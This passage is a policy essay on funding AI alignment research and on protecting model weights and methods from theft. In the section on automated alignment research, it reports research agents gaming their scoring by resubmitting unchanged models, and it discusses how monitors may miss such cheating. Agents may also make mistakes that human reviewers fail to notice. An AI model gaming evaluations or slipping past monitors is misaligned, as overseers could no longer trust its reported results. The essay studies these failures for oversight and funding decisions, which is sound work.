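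OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, it said that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, but that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation’s roadmap". Resolution, a new non-profit led by AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is more critical. Its founders think most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. The founders are not neutral, because they compete with those companies for staff, but Anthropic has admitted that existing methods fall short. After its models were involved in hacking incidents, it wrote that its pre-release checks had not indicated such severe misalignment.

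Academics also have trouble doing some of this work without help. A mathematician may need little more than time, but a researcher who trains models can easily need more computing power than a university will provide.

Public money might still add very little. If a company would have paid for a project anyway, a grant only saves the company money. Outside researchers may also lack access to the models that matter most, and a method that works on a small public model can fail on a much larger secret one. Resolution predicts that companies will keep some of their best models from general use for long periods and share them only with organizations that have strong security. Public money therefore seems most useful for problems that companies neglect and that outside researchers can study with the models they have, unless the government can arrange access to better ones.

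### What the Alignment Project paid for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. By 20 February 2026 new backers had raised the total to over £27 million, and AISI had chosen 60 projects, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects are in eight countries, and grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

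Three projects show how varied the work is. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens if a system deliberately forgets some of what it learns. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that behaves more predictably than the usual ones, which might let developers steer a model away from misaligned behaviour during training.

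AISI's announcements don't divide the £27 million between public and private money. OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves at most about £21 million from governments. The true figure is lower, because Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders also contributed. The public backers include AISI, the British research agencies UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes.

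The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes over £27 million as already awarded to over 60 projects, which would put the average grant close to £450,000 (£27 million ÷ 60). The average was less certain in February, when the government described the money as "available" and was planning a second round. AISI might have kept some back, and part of the total might have been cloud credits or gone on administration. If AISI had awarded the first 60 projects only the £15 million it had at launch, the average would have been £250,000. A typical grant could also be far from the average. If 20 projects received £1 million each, the other 40 would share £7 million, or £175,000 each.

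The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised that a second round would open in summer 2026. In mid-August applications were still closed, and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason, but the change could be because Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the project had chosen to start Resolution, or because the government was moving AISI to a different department. The extra £120 million for AISI in the October Budget might pay for another round, but the government did not say how much of it was for alignment.

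### Choosing problems and ways to pay

AISI chose a wide range for the first 60 projects because it wanted ideas from fields such as economics, learning theory and cognitive science. When OpenAI joined, it sensibly argued that research on today's methods may lose much of its value if a breakthrough changes how developers build AI, so some of the money should go to work that would still matter. But each field gets only a few projects, and there may be nobody to follow up a promising result. A government with £5 million rather than £27 million would probably do better to choose two or three problems and fund several teams on each.

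The problem should determine the form of payment.

| Form | When it works well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nobody can specify the result in advance | The researcher receives the money even if the work goes nowhere |
| Prize | Success is easy to recognize | Only people who can pay their own way take part |
| Contract | The government wants a definite product, such as a new set of tests | Officials ask for the wrong thing |
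| In-house team | The work needs secret information or unreleased models | Key people leave together |

Some of Resolution's planned work shows the limits of prizes. Its researchers want to prove that, under stated assumptions, training for long enough on enough data reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerably low level. Once somebody has written down the exact claim, a government could offer a prize for the proof. But Resolution's founders point out that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A government could use a grant to pay for that work, which the prize would not cover.

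A weakness of in-house teams is that knowledge can leave with the staff. AISI lost much of its knowledge about alignment funding when Irving's group left. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, which limits the loss to the public. But a government that relies on an in-house team should keep good records of why it funded each project, so that a successor can take over.

Researchers may need computing power as well as money. At launch, the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, as DIGIT reported, and it put applicants in touch with private investors who might back a commercial product. Credits cost little for a cloud company with spare capacity to provide, but they tie the researcher to that company's service and cannot pay a salary, while cash can cover both computing and salaries. The simplest approach is to let applicants state how much money and computing power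 they need, and to meet part of the demand for computing with machines the government already owns.

### Reviewing proposals and judging results

More than 800 teams from 466 institutions applied to the Alignment Project. AISI assessed all the applications and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them more closely. About 7.5% of all applicants and 59% of shortlisted teams received a grant.

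At those odds, a field with few researchers loses a lot of time to applications. Assuming each first application took one person a week, the 800 applications took about 17 years of work. A two-page first stage would waste much less time, and AISI could still ask the 101 for more detail.

In a small field, reviewers and applicants often know one another. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, received one of the grants. Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders, says the board guides the project's strategy, so he may have had no part in the decision, and the grant may be deserved. The programme should publish who withdrew from which decisions, because outsiders have no other way to know.

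Company money could also influence which projects are funded. OpenAI said its £5.6 million contribution would not affect how the programme selects projects. Even if OpenAI kept to that, an official who hopes for another contribution has a reason to avoid funding a proposal designed to expose a weakness in its methods. Putting company contributions into a common fund for several years at a time would reduce this pressure, because no single decision could affect the next payment.

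The Alignment Project's grants are too recent to judge fairly by their results. Few projects that started in 2026 could have finished by the end of the year, and counting early papers would mostly favour teams that chose quick problems. The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund judges progress as the work goes on. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. Such milestones suit a team building a set of tests, but they suit a theorist badly because nobody can schedule a proof. They also encourage applicants to promise only what they already know how to do. A small non-profit may struggle to pay salaries while it waits for the money, although the fund can sometimes pay in advance.

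When a grant ends, funders can better judge theoretical work by whether other researchers have checked the result and built on it, and experimental work by whether an independent team gets the same result on a model the first team never used. They should also count a convincing negative result as a success, since it stops other people from spending years on the same idea.

### Other public programmes

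The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on AI safety and security, only part of which is alignment. Applicants must propose work that would not happen without the grant, which is the right test of whether public money adds anything. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants, now closed to applicants, paid for 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures. ARIA, the UK's agency for funding ambitious research, runs Safeguarded AI, which draws on mathematicians who specialize in proving that software behaves as intended. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the programme's funding as open in September 2026.

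Canada contributes through a programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers received money from this programme as part of the Alignment Project. A total of national programmes can therefore include the same grant twice, once under Canada and once under the UK. ARIA's funding may also be counted twice, because ARIA backs the Alignment Project and has its own programme.

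No American federal agency or EU institution appears on the project's list of backers. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, which Karnofsky suggested, have budgets that cover everything from astronomy to aircraft, so comparing them with the UK requires reading the individual grants. A programme on "safe" or "trustworthy" AI may pay for work on privacy or the reliability of military equipment, which is useful but may do nothing to keep a very capable system under control. One way to sort the grants is by whether their results would still help if the AI system were better than its supervisors at the task.

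A country without its own programme can start by joining an existing one, as Canada and Australia did. It then needs only a few officials and can use another government's reviewers, though it has less say in choosing the problems.

### Private money and Resolution

Public programmes are small compared with the philanthropic money now available. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That is nearly 30 times the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $35 million), although the $1 billion covers more than alignment.

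| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m, of which $52m is conditional | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI | over $70m for two years | Coefficient Giving |
| The first 60 Alignment Project grants | up to about $35m | Governments, companies and philanthropists |
| FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit | over $30m | Several funders |
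| 27 research projects | over $10m | Schmidt Sciences |

The FAR.AI figure comes from its own announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* confirms the largest of these. The non-profit receives a base amount of $108 million, and another $52 million if its hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. The base amount is about three times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier, 80 people would cost $24 million a year. Three years at full size would leave $36 million of the base amount for computing and for the grants Resolution plans to make.

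The best argument for still spending public money on alignment research is that private money, though abundant, comes from few sources. Resolution, for example, has had only one funder so far, Coefficient Giving. Resolution thinks a lot of new money may soon arrive through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's planned IPO. Researchers who depend on that money may find it harder to argue that those companies should stop what they are doing. Resolution stayed independent of AI companies partly because it might need to warn the public loudly. Government funding could protect the same freedom in other groups, though it would bring its own pressures when the government also invests in AI.

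The large donations may also worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution admits that its own hiring may add to the shortage, and it does not plan to take on people who still need much mentoring. Governments already know how to fund doctorates and early academic posts, so training new researchers may be a better use of £10 million than adding 8% to Resolution's grant.

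### Research that makes AI more capable

Alignment research can speed up the development it is supposed to make safe. Irving played an important early part in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. The Alignment Project may have funded a smaller example, the Stanford team's test of whether changing a common model design can speed up training and improve performance.

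Refusing to fund anything with commercial value would exclude much of the field, since a model that reliably does what its user wants is both safer and easier to sell. A grant of a few hundred thousand pounds is unlikely to change how fast AI advances when large companies are already working on that. The concern about speeding up AI is still strong enough to affect the choice of projects. Reviewers can ask what a company would do with a successful result, and whether it would soon have found that result anyway. Resolution intends to review its work for possible harmful uses before publishing, and a government can make such a review a condition of its grants. In the Stanford case, a cautious funder could pay for the experiments on steering a model's behaviour and leave the ones on speed to others, if the two can be separated.

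### Whether anyone can pick the right projects

Officials may be bad at spotting good alignment research. Experts did much of the choosing in the Alignment Project. That only partly answers the objection, because the experts disagree about what will work. Resolution says it knows of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

A funder that backs many different projects can do a lot of good even if it doesn't pick them well. Suppose it funds 60 projects, each with an independent 2% chance of an important success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. If good reviewers choose projects with a 4% chance each, it rises to about 91%.

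The 2% is invented, and the projects are not really independent. If all 60 relied on the same mistaken idea about how AI will develop, they would fail together. This is a practical reason to fund varied projects, as the Alignment Project does, and not to let one small group of experts choose them all. Reviewers who can't rank the last 20 good proposals could draw lots for the remaining places, which would take less time and reduce the influence of personal connections.

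### How fast a grant can move

Public funders often take much longer than private ones.

| Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 205 days from launch to awards |
| AISI's Challenge Fund | Up to about 10 weeks from application to decision, on its own timetable |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
| Coefficient Giving's $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute | 12 days from first conversation to approval |

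At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. A government could do the same for small grants, but this would be harder to justify for large ones, because taxpayers are entitled to fair competition and an explanation of who got the money. Quick approval also favours famous applicants. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Irving was already well known in the field, but an unknown researcher at a small university benefits from an open call that lasts for months.

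The Challenge Fund shows that a public body can plan to decide on small grants within weeks. A government could do the same for grants of up to £200,000, then quickly give more money to teams whose early work holds up. The gap between funding rounds may do more harm than slow decisions within a round. More than a year after the Alignment Project opened, researchers who had missed the first round still had no second round to apply to.

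### Computing power or people's time

AI agents can now do some alignment research, so a government might get more for its money by buying computing power than by paying salaries. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a test of such agents at Anthropic in August. The test covered ten known failures, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small public model so that it failed less often.

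Each agent began by reading a survey of earlier research written by other agents. It then proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the answers of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model. All five agents could see the result before trying again, and they continued for up to 48 hours.

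The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A method that achieved 40%, 40% and 10% would score (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 25%. A zero on any test would make the whole score zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

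The leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents found a better method than the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports an earlier experiment in which agents outperformed human researchers on a different problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

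An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150. This price gap makes the agents look better than the evidence justifies. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates real performance a little. Chen and colleagues therefore say the comparison is not direct. Still, on three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's other abilities, even though every contributor had published on at least one of the ten failures. A funder should therefore expect many plausible proposals to fail, and pay for short trials before large projects.

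For this kind of research, a government would run out of good tests long before it ran out of computing power. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs 5 × 48 × $4 = $960, and about 150 half-hour training runs would add $300, assuming the chips cost $4 an hour. That is roughly $1,260 a failure, before the cost of scoring, so one Alignment Project grant of £450,000 could pay for more than 400 such searches, but nobody has good tests for 400 different failures. Each failure needs several tests, because when the agents tried to improve results on only one, the gains did not carry over to others. People have to design these tests and check that they measure the right thing. A public body could commission new tests and keep some secret, as a check on methods that companies develop.

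Larger experiments need more computing power. Failures that appear only when an AI agent works for days may take many long runs to study, and Resolution expects to need a great deal of computing power for its own automated research. Some experiments also need access to unreleased models, which funding alone cannot provide. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score had risen to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. No university could have run this experiment, because only Anthropic had the early version. Outsiders can repeat the main experiment, because it used public models and Anthropic has released the software. They could also use the software to make models more capable, by replacing the safety tests with tests of ability.

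A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts it caught became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to hide.

A more serious limit is that these failures were easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is harder to measure. Somebody has to judge whether good behaviour in tests means good behaviour in the world, and people often get such questions wrong in predictable ways. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. They may also make mistakes no person would, such as giving a file a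 name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Irving co-wrote the paper and now runs an organization that is betting heavily on automation, so he is not simply hostile to it.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five studies by such agents conclude that a new model is safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If there is also a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes all of them miss it, the chance rises to just over 5%, more than 150 times as high. Funding another hundred studies by the same agents would barely reduce that risk, because the shared flaw would remain. Funding a team that uses different methods, and preferably a different company's models, could reduce it.

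For now, public funders have good reason to spend most of their alignment money on people, and to add enough computing power for those people to use agents well. The balance should change if reviewers prove able to catch the agents' mistakes. To measure this, a funder could plant known errors in 20 pieces of automated research and ask reviewers to find them. If reviewers find the errors in 19 of them, the funder could reasonably buy more automated research next. If they find the errors in only eight, the money should go into better ways of checking the research.

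## Protecting AI models and secrets from theft

Alignment research protects people only if the model in use includes its results. A thief can run a stolen model without safeguards, and the company that built it can no longer delay its release, restrict who uses it, or withdraw it after finding a flaw. A government that was waiting for more evidence before setting rules also loses many of its options.

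Thieves may want a company's model weights, its research methods, or only the use of a running model. The weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief has to pay only the running cost. By 2024, at least one model, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently after ranking among the best of their time.

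Research methods are harder to define. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count any technique or know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code, but some of the most valuable are ideas that one engineer could explain to another in casual conversation.

A rival can also learn from a model without copying its weights. In distillation, developers ask somebody else's model many questions and train their own to imitate the answers. In April 2026, the White House accused China of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale, according to Government Executive (2026). A company can close the accounts involved, so it has more control than it would over stolen weights, but the rival keeps whatever its own model has learned.

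Possible thieves range from hobbyists to the intelligence services of the most powerful states, and some are employees. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a former Google engineer was found guilty in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, who prosecutors allege hid a recorder in an executive conference room. As reported, both cases involved the kind of information people carry in documents and conversations, not model weights.

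### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. Each of its security levels (SLs) describes the protection a company needs against one group and all weaker ones. This scale is now common in discussions of AI security.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
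|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
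| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ as much in how high a priority the target is for the attacker as in the attacker's skill. A leading state can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A company therefore has to judge how badly a foreign government wants its model, and that may change within months if the model turns out to be unusually capable.

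The size of the weights helps the defender, because limiting the rate at which data can leave makes them slow to copy. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and sit behind hardware that lets out no more than 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take more than seven months. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful, but others thought they would achieve little and badly disrupt legitimate work.

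A company can't make up for weak security in one place by spending more in another. A well-secured data centre is of little help if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights somewhere less secure. This makes a company's security level easy to overstate, since a company that meets most of a level's requirements may still be open to the attackers that level is supposed to stop.

The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A government that pays for SL5 therefore can't be sure how much protection it will get. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

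### Where companies and official guidance stood in 2026

Outsiders could not tell which level the leading companies had reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, a researcher says that companies do not announce their levels and that some developers still keep weights on laptops. Any copy kept that way falls short of SL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have many of the lower-level measures for protecting methods, but they did not inspect any company. The reporting rule that the US government dropped would have helped to settle the question.

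US government guidance had only begun to address the problem. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test highly capable AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise companies to give agents as little access as possible, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and pay particular attention to ways of copying the weights. These controls would also hinder thieves.

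But the guidance is mainly about "uninstructed" actions, in which agents act outside their permitted limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that actions directed by a hostile outsider do not count. Under this definition, a spy stealing a model is an ordinary cybersecurity problem, so a company could follow all ten practices carefully and still be unprepared for a patient foreign intelligence service.

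The most detailed work on the highest security level came from outside these agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a paper from May 2026, proposes a first set of requirements for AI data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. It aims for rules that can be updated and that let researchers stay productive. The draft is a useful start, but it is not binding. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

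### What governments can do, in order of force

The table starts with the least drastic step. The costs and lead times are rough estimates that assume $300,000 a year for each specialist, as in the earlier sections, and a government that already has some people with the right skills.

| Step | Cost to government | Lead time | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share intelligence on threats | $3 million a year for ten analysts | Weeks for general warnings, up to a year or more for secret ones | Companies already knew, or cannot act on what they hear |
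| Test companies' defences | $6 million a year for a team of 20 | 6 to 12 months | The same weaknesses turn up in the next test |
| Help to vet staff | A few thousand dollars a person | 6 months to over a year | New staff wait for months, and too many people still have access |
| Publish voluntary standards | A few million dollars | 1 to 2 years | Companies adopt the easy parts |
| Put standards in contracts | Higher prices and paid inspectors | 2 to 3 years | Suppliers certify themselves and then fail inspections, or refuse the work |
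| Require standards by law | A permanent inspectorate, besides companies' own costs | 3 years or more | Companies have perfect paperwork and poor security, or stop work because they cannot comply |

In June 2026, the White House told national security agencies to help protect AI companies in its memorandum NSPM-11. The NSA's AI Security Center has the largest role. According to Horizon, the support includes help with vetting, stronger data centres, joint exercises in which testers attack a company's systems, and security research that companies could not do alone. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the agencies had 120 days to formalize these partnerships, and Mondaq notes that participation is voluntary for companies.

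The agencies could meet that deadline just by signing agreements, so legislators should ask for other evidence that the partnerships work. Each company could record how many warnings it received, how many were new to it, and what it changed in response. If a company changed nothing after ten warnings, either its security was already excellent or the warnings were poor, and testing its defences would show which.

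Testing is especially important because successful thefts may stay hidden. RAND writes that the most persistent intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and government experts told RAND that most attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A year without a known theft is therefore weak evidence of good security. Letting an authorized team try to reach a harmless dummy file is more informative. If the team succeeds in six of ten exercises and the company notices only two of them, ministers learn of the problem without waiting for a real theft. The company should also repair the weaknesses the team finds and let it try again, because a test without repairs only produces a list of weaknesses that would help a thief.

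**Vetting.** Background checks are slow, and a company can often reduce the risk of insider theft more by giving fewer people access. Suppose each person who can reach the weights has a 0.1% chance a year of helping a thief, whether for money or under threat. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one helps is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Vetting that halves each person's risk lowers this to about 22%, while cutting the number to 30 without vetting lowers it to about 3%. The percentages are invented, but the comparison is a reason for a government to ask a company to shorten its access list before vetting the people on it. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

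A short access list protects against insiders of any nationality without requiring anyone to guess who is loyal. Some campaigners would focus on nationality instead. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, Mint reports. Foreign governments do put pressure on their citizens abroad, so vetting should consider it. But a general ban on foreign nationals would exclude a significant share of the experts in the United States and do nothing about citizens who need money or hold a grudge.

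A voluntary standard lets a company's board, insurers and customers ask precise questions. It also gives a government wording to use later in a contract or law, which helps if the danger grows quickly. But nobody has to check whether companies comply. The October practices recommend independent outside auditors. If companies published which practices the auditors had confirmed, they would be under some pressure to follow the standard, at little cost to the government.

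The US defence department already requires suppliers that handle sensitive information to meet security standards. RAND based SL3 partly on two of these, NIST SP 800-171 and the highest level of the department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Much of the wording that an AI contract would need therefore exists, as do people who know how to check compliance.

A company can avoid a contract condition by turning down the contract. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Training Gemini Ultra alone cost about that much, so the Pentagon can't expect several companies to rebuild their data centres for a share of the money. Larger orders would give it more influence. The government may also care more about other contract terms.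 The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the central demand in the new contracts is that no company be able to disable or degrade the AI that the government depends on. If negotiators use their leverage to secure that, they may have little left for protecting the weights.

**Legal requirements.** A law applies even to companies that do not want government business. The 2026 framework would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies define hazard levels for AI within six months and set safeguards for each level, much as the United States does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. It is sensible to match security to the danger, because a model that can do little harm does not need an isolated network. But six months is very short when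 experts still disagree about what SL4 should contain. Inspectors can enforce simple rules, such as a short access list or a ban on keeping copies of a model on laptops, much sooner than a complete standard.

Export law provides a narrower power. Horizon reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to restrict foreign access to a particular advanced model. This controls whom a company may serve, so it may hinder distillation by foreign customers, but it does not stop anyone from stealing the model.

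### Where tighter security stops being low-risk

Winter and Bullock's claim that the preparatory steps they favour would place only negligible burdens on AI companies holds for the lowest levels of security but not the highest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two levels of protection for research methods slow a company's work very little. At the third, people begin to notice the restrictions, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. The fourth brings strict travel policies, reviews of what employees publish, and searches of people leaving secure rooms. The fifth ends remote work on protected methods and may require on-site living quarters.

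Requiring security by law therefore stops being a low-risk step somewhere between SL3 and SL4. Companies can keep training models while they work towards SL3, but a law that forbade training without SL5 would have stopped all such training in 2024, if RAND was right that nobody could reach that level. Some supporters of a halt may want such a law, but they should openly defend it as a halt. Legislators who want better security without stopping development should set deadlines that a well-run company can meet, and the first consequence of missing one should be a fine and a plan to fix the problems.

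Even voluntary help from an intelligence agency carries a different risk. An agency that tests a company's defences learns where they are weak, and one that vets the staff learns about their debts, families and politics. A future government could use this information against a company it disliked. Written limits on how the agency may use the information, with an outside body checking that it follows them, would reduce this risk with few drawbacks.

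The government can also prepare for the higher security levels without imposing them. Secure buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers all take years to arrange, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need them to begin early. Suppose a data centre that could meet SL5 takes three years to build, and the first year is spent on design and permits that cost $10 million. A government that pays for the first year now can stop there if the danger fades, or have the building ready a year sooner if the danger grows. This is a real option, as described earlier, and it costs a small fraction of the price of the whole building. NSPM-11 may lead to something similar, because it orders a computing plan that includes high-security AI facilities, although these are for national security agencies rather than AI companies.

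### What preventing a theft buys

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If this gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best closed one in about four months. Preventing the theft of a leading closed model therefore protects about four months of lead if the model has just been finished, and about one month if it was finished three months ago.

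Security reduces the chance of theft without removing it, so its expected benefit is less than the 4 months gained by preventing a theft. Suppose better security cuts the chance that somebody steals a new model as soon as it is finished from 20% to 5%. The expected gain is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 months. If the model takes a year to develop and the extra security slows the work by 5%, it arrives 0.6 months late, which cancels the company's expected gain in its race with rivals.

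People who mainly want their country to be first should therefore care a great deal about how much security slows researchers down. Measures that barely slow them, such as removing spare copies of the weights, are easily worth it. SL5 probably isn't, unless the chance of theft is high or the lead is longer than four months. Other estimates of the lead range from about three to eight months, depending on the models and skills compared. With an eight-month lead, the same security would be worth 1.2 months of lead.

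The calculation is different for someone who cares more about safety than about winning. Suppose the company finds a dangerous flaw one month after finishing the model and needs two months to fix it. If the weights are secure, it can fix the flaw and still release the model a month before open models catch up. If a thief has the weights, the flawed version is in use throughout those two months, perhaps by a government or criminal group that has no interest in fixing it. The 18-day figure leaves this out. It also counts a slower pace only as a loss, though a cautious government might welcome it.

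Four months, however, is less time than many security clearances take, and far less than most laws take to pass. Protecting one model's weights for that long gives officials time to use the powers and staff they already have, but very little chance to acquire new ones. The protection is worth more if the company keeps it up for every new model, because then somebody can always test the newest system before everyone has it.

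The estimate has other weaknesses. A thief needs many chips to make much use of a leading model, so a theft by a small group may shorten the lead by less than estimated. The best closed model may also be unreleased, which would make the true lead longer. And if open models keep up partly through distillation, their lag would grow once companies prevented it, so protecting running models might gain more time than protecting the weights.

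### Why stolen methods may matter for longer

A stolen method can improve every model a thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model, which newer ones soon overtake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of better methods lets each chip do the work of about 2.8 chips (2^(12/8)).

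If a rival with 10,000 chips and methods a year out of date steals the current methods and can use all of them, its chips will do the work of about 28,000 chips using the old methods. The benefit lasts until the rival would have discovered the methods itself or they would have been published. If that takes two years, the stolen methods are useful for six times as long as the four-month lead that stealing model weights would remove.

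This is close to the worst case, because much progress comes from research that anyone can read, so a rival is unlikely to be a full year behind on everything. Some secrets stay valuable for only a few weeks. A thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers to apply a new method, and a group without them may gain nothing unless it can sell what it took. DeepSeek's efficient models suggest that a capable rival can find some good methods independently, although the company also learned from other models through distillation. The argument for protecting methods is therefore strongest against a state that has the data and engineers but is short of chips, since better methods would reduce the number of chips it needs.

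Methods are also much harder to protect. A company can lock its weights in a few data centres, but its researchers need to know the methods to do their work. The experts in the 2026 study worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in casual conversation or at a conference. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that each person learns only what their job requires. At the second level, a team keeps sensitive work to itself. The third adds formal groups with lists of members, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups.

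Dividing knowledge in this way hinders research more than locking up a file does, because new ideas often come from combining work in different areas. A company might reasonably protect its weights at SL4 and most of its methods at SL2, with stricter protection for the few ideas that would help a rival for years. Governments could help by telling companies which methods foreign intelligence services are looking for, since companies have no good way to find this out themselves.

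### Objections to tighter security

Tighter security can deepen secrecy and rivalry. A country that hides its AI work may look further ahead than it is, and rivals may speed up in response, as Americans did when they overestimated Soviet missiles. Some of this can't be avoided. But poor security also gives a company reason to hurry, because holding back a model achieves little if a rival will soon steal it. A company can protect its weights and methods while still publishing what its models can do, its safety test results and its security level. Rivals need that information to judge whether a race is necessary, and it would be of little use to a thief.

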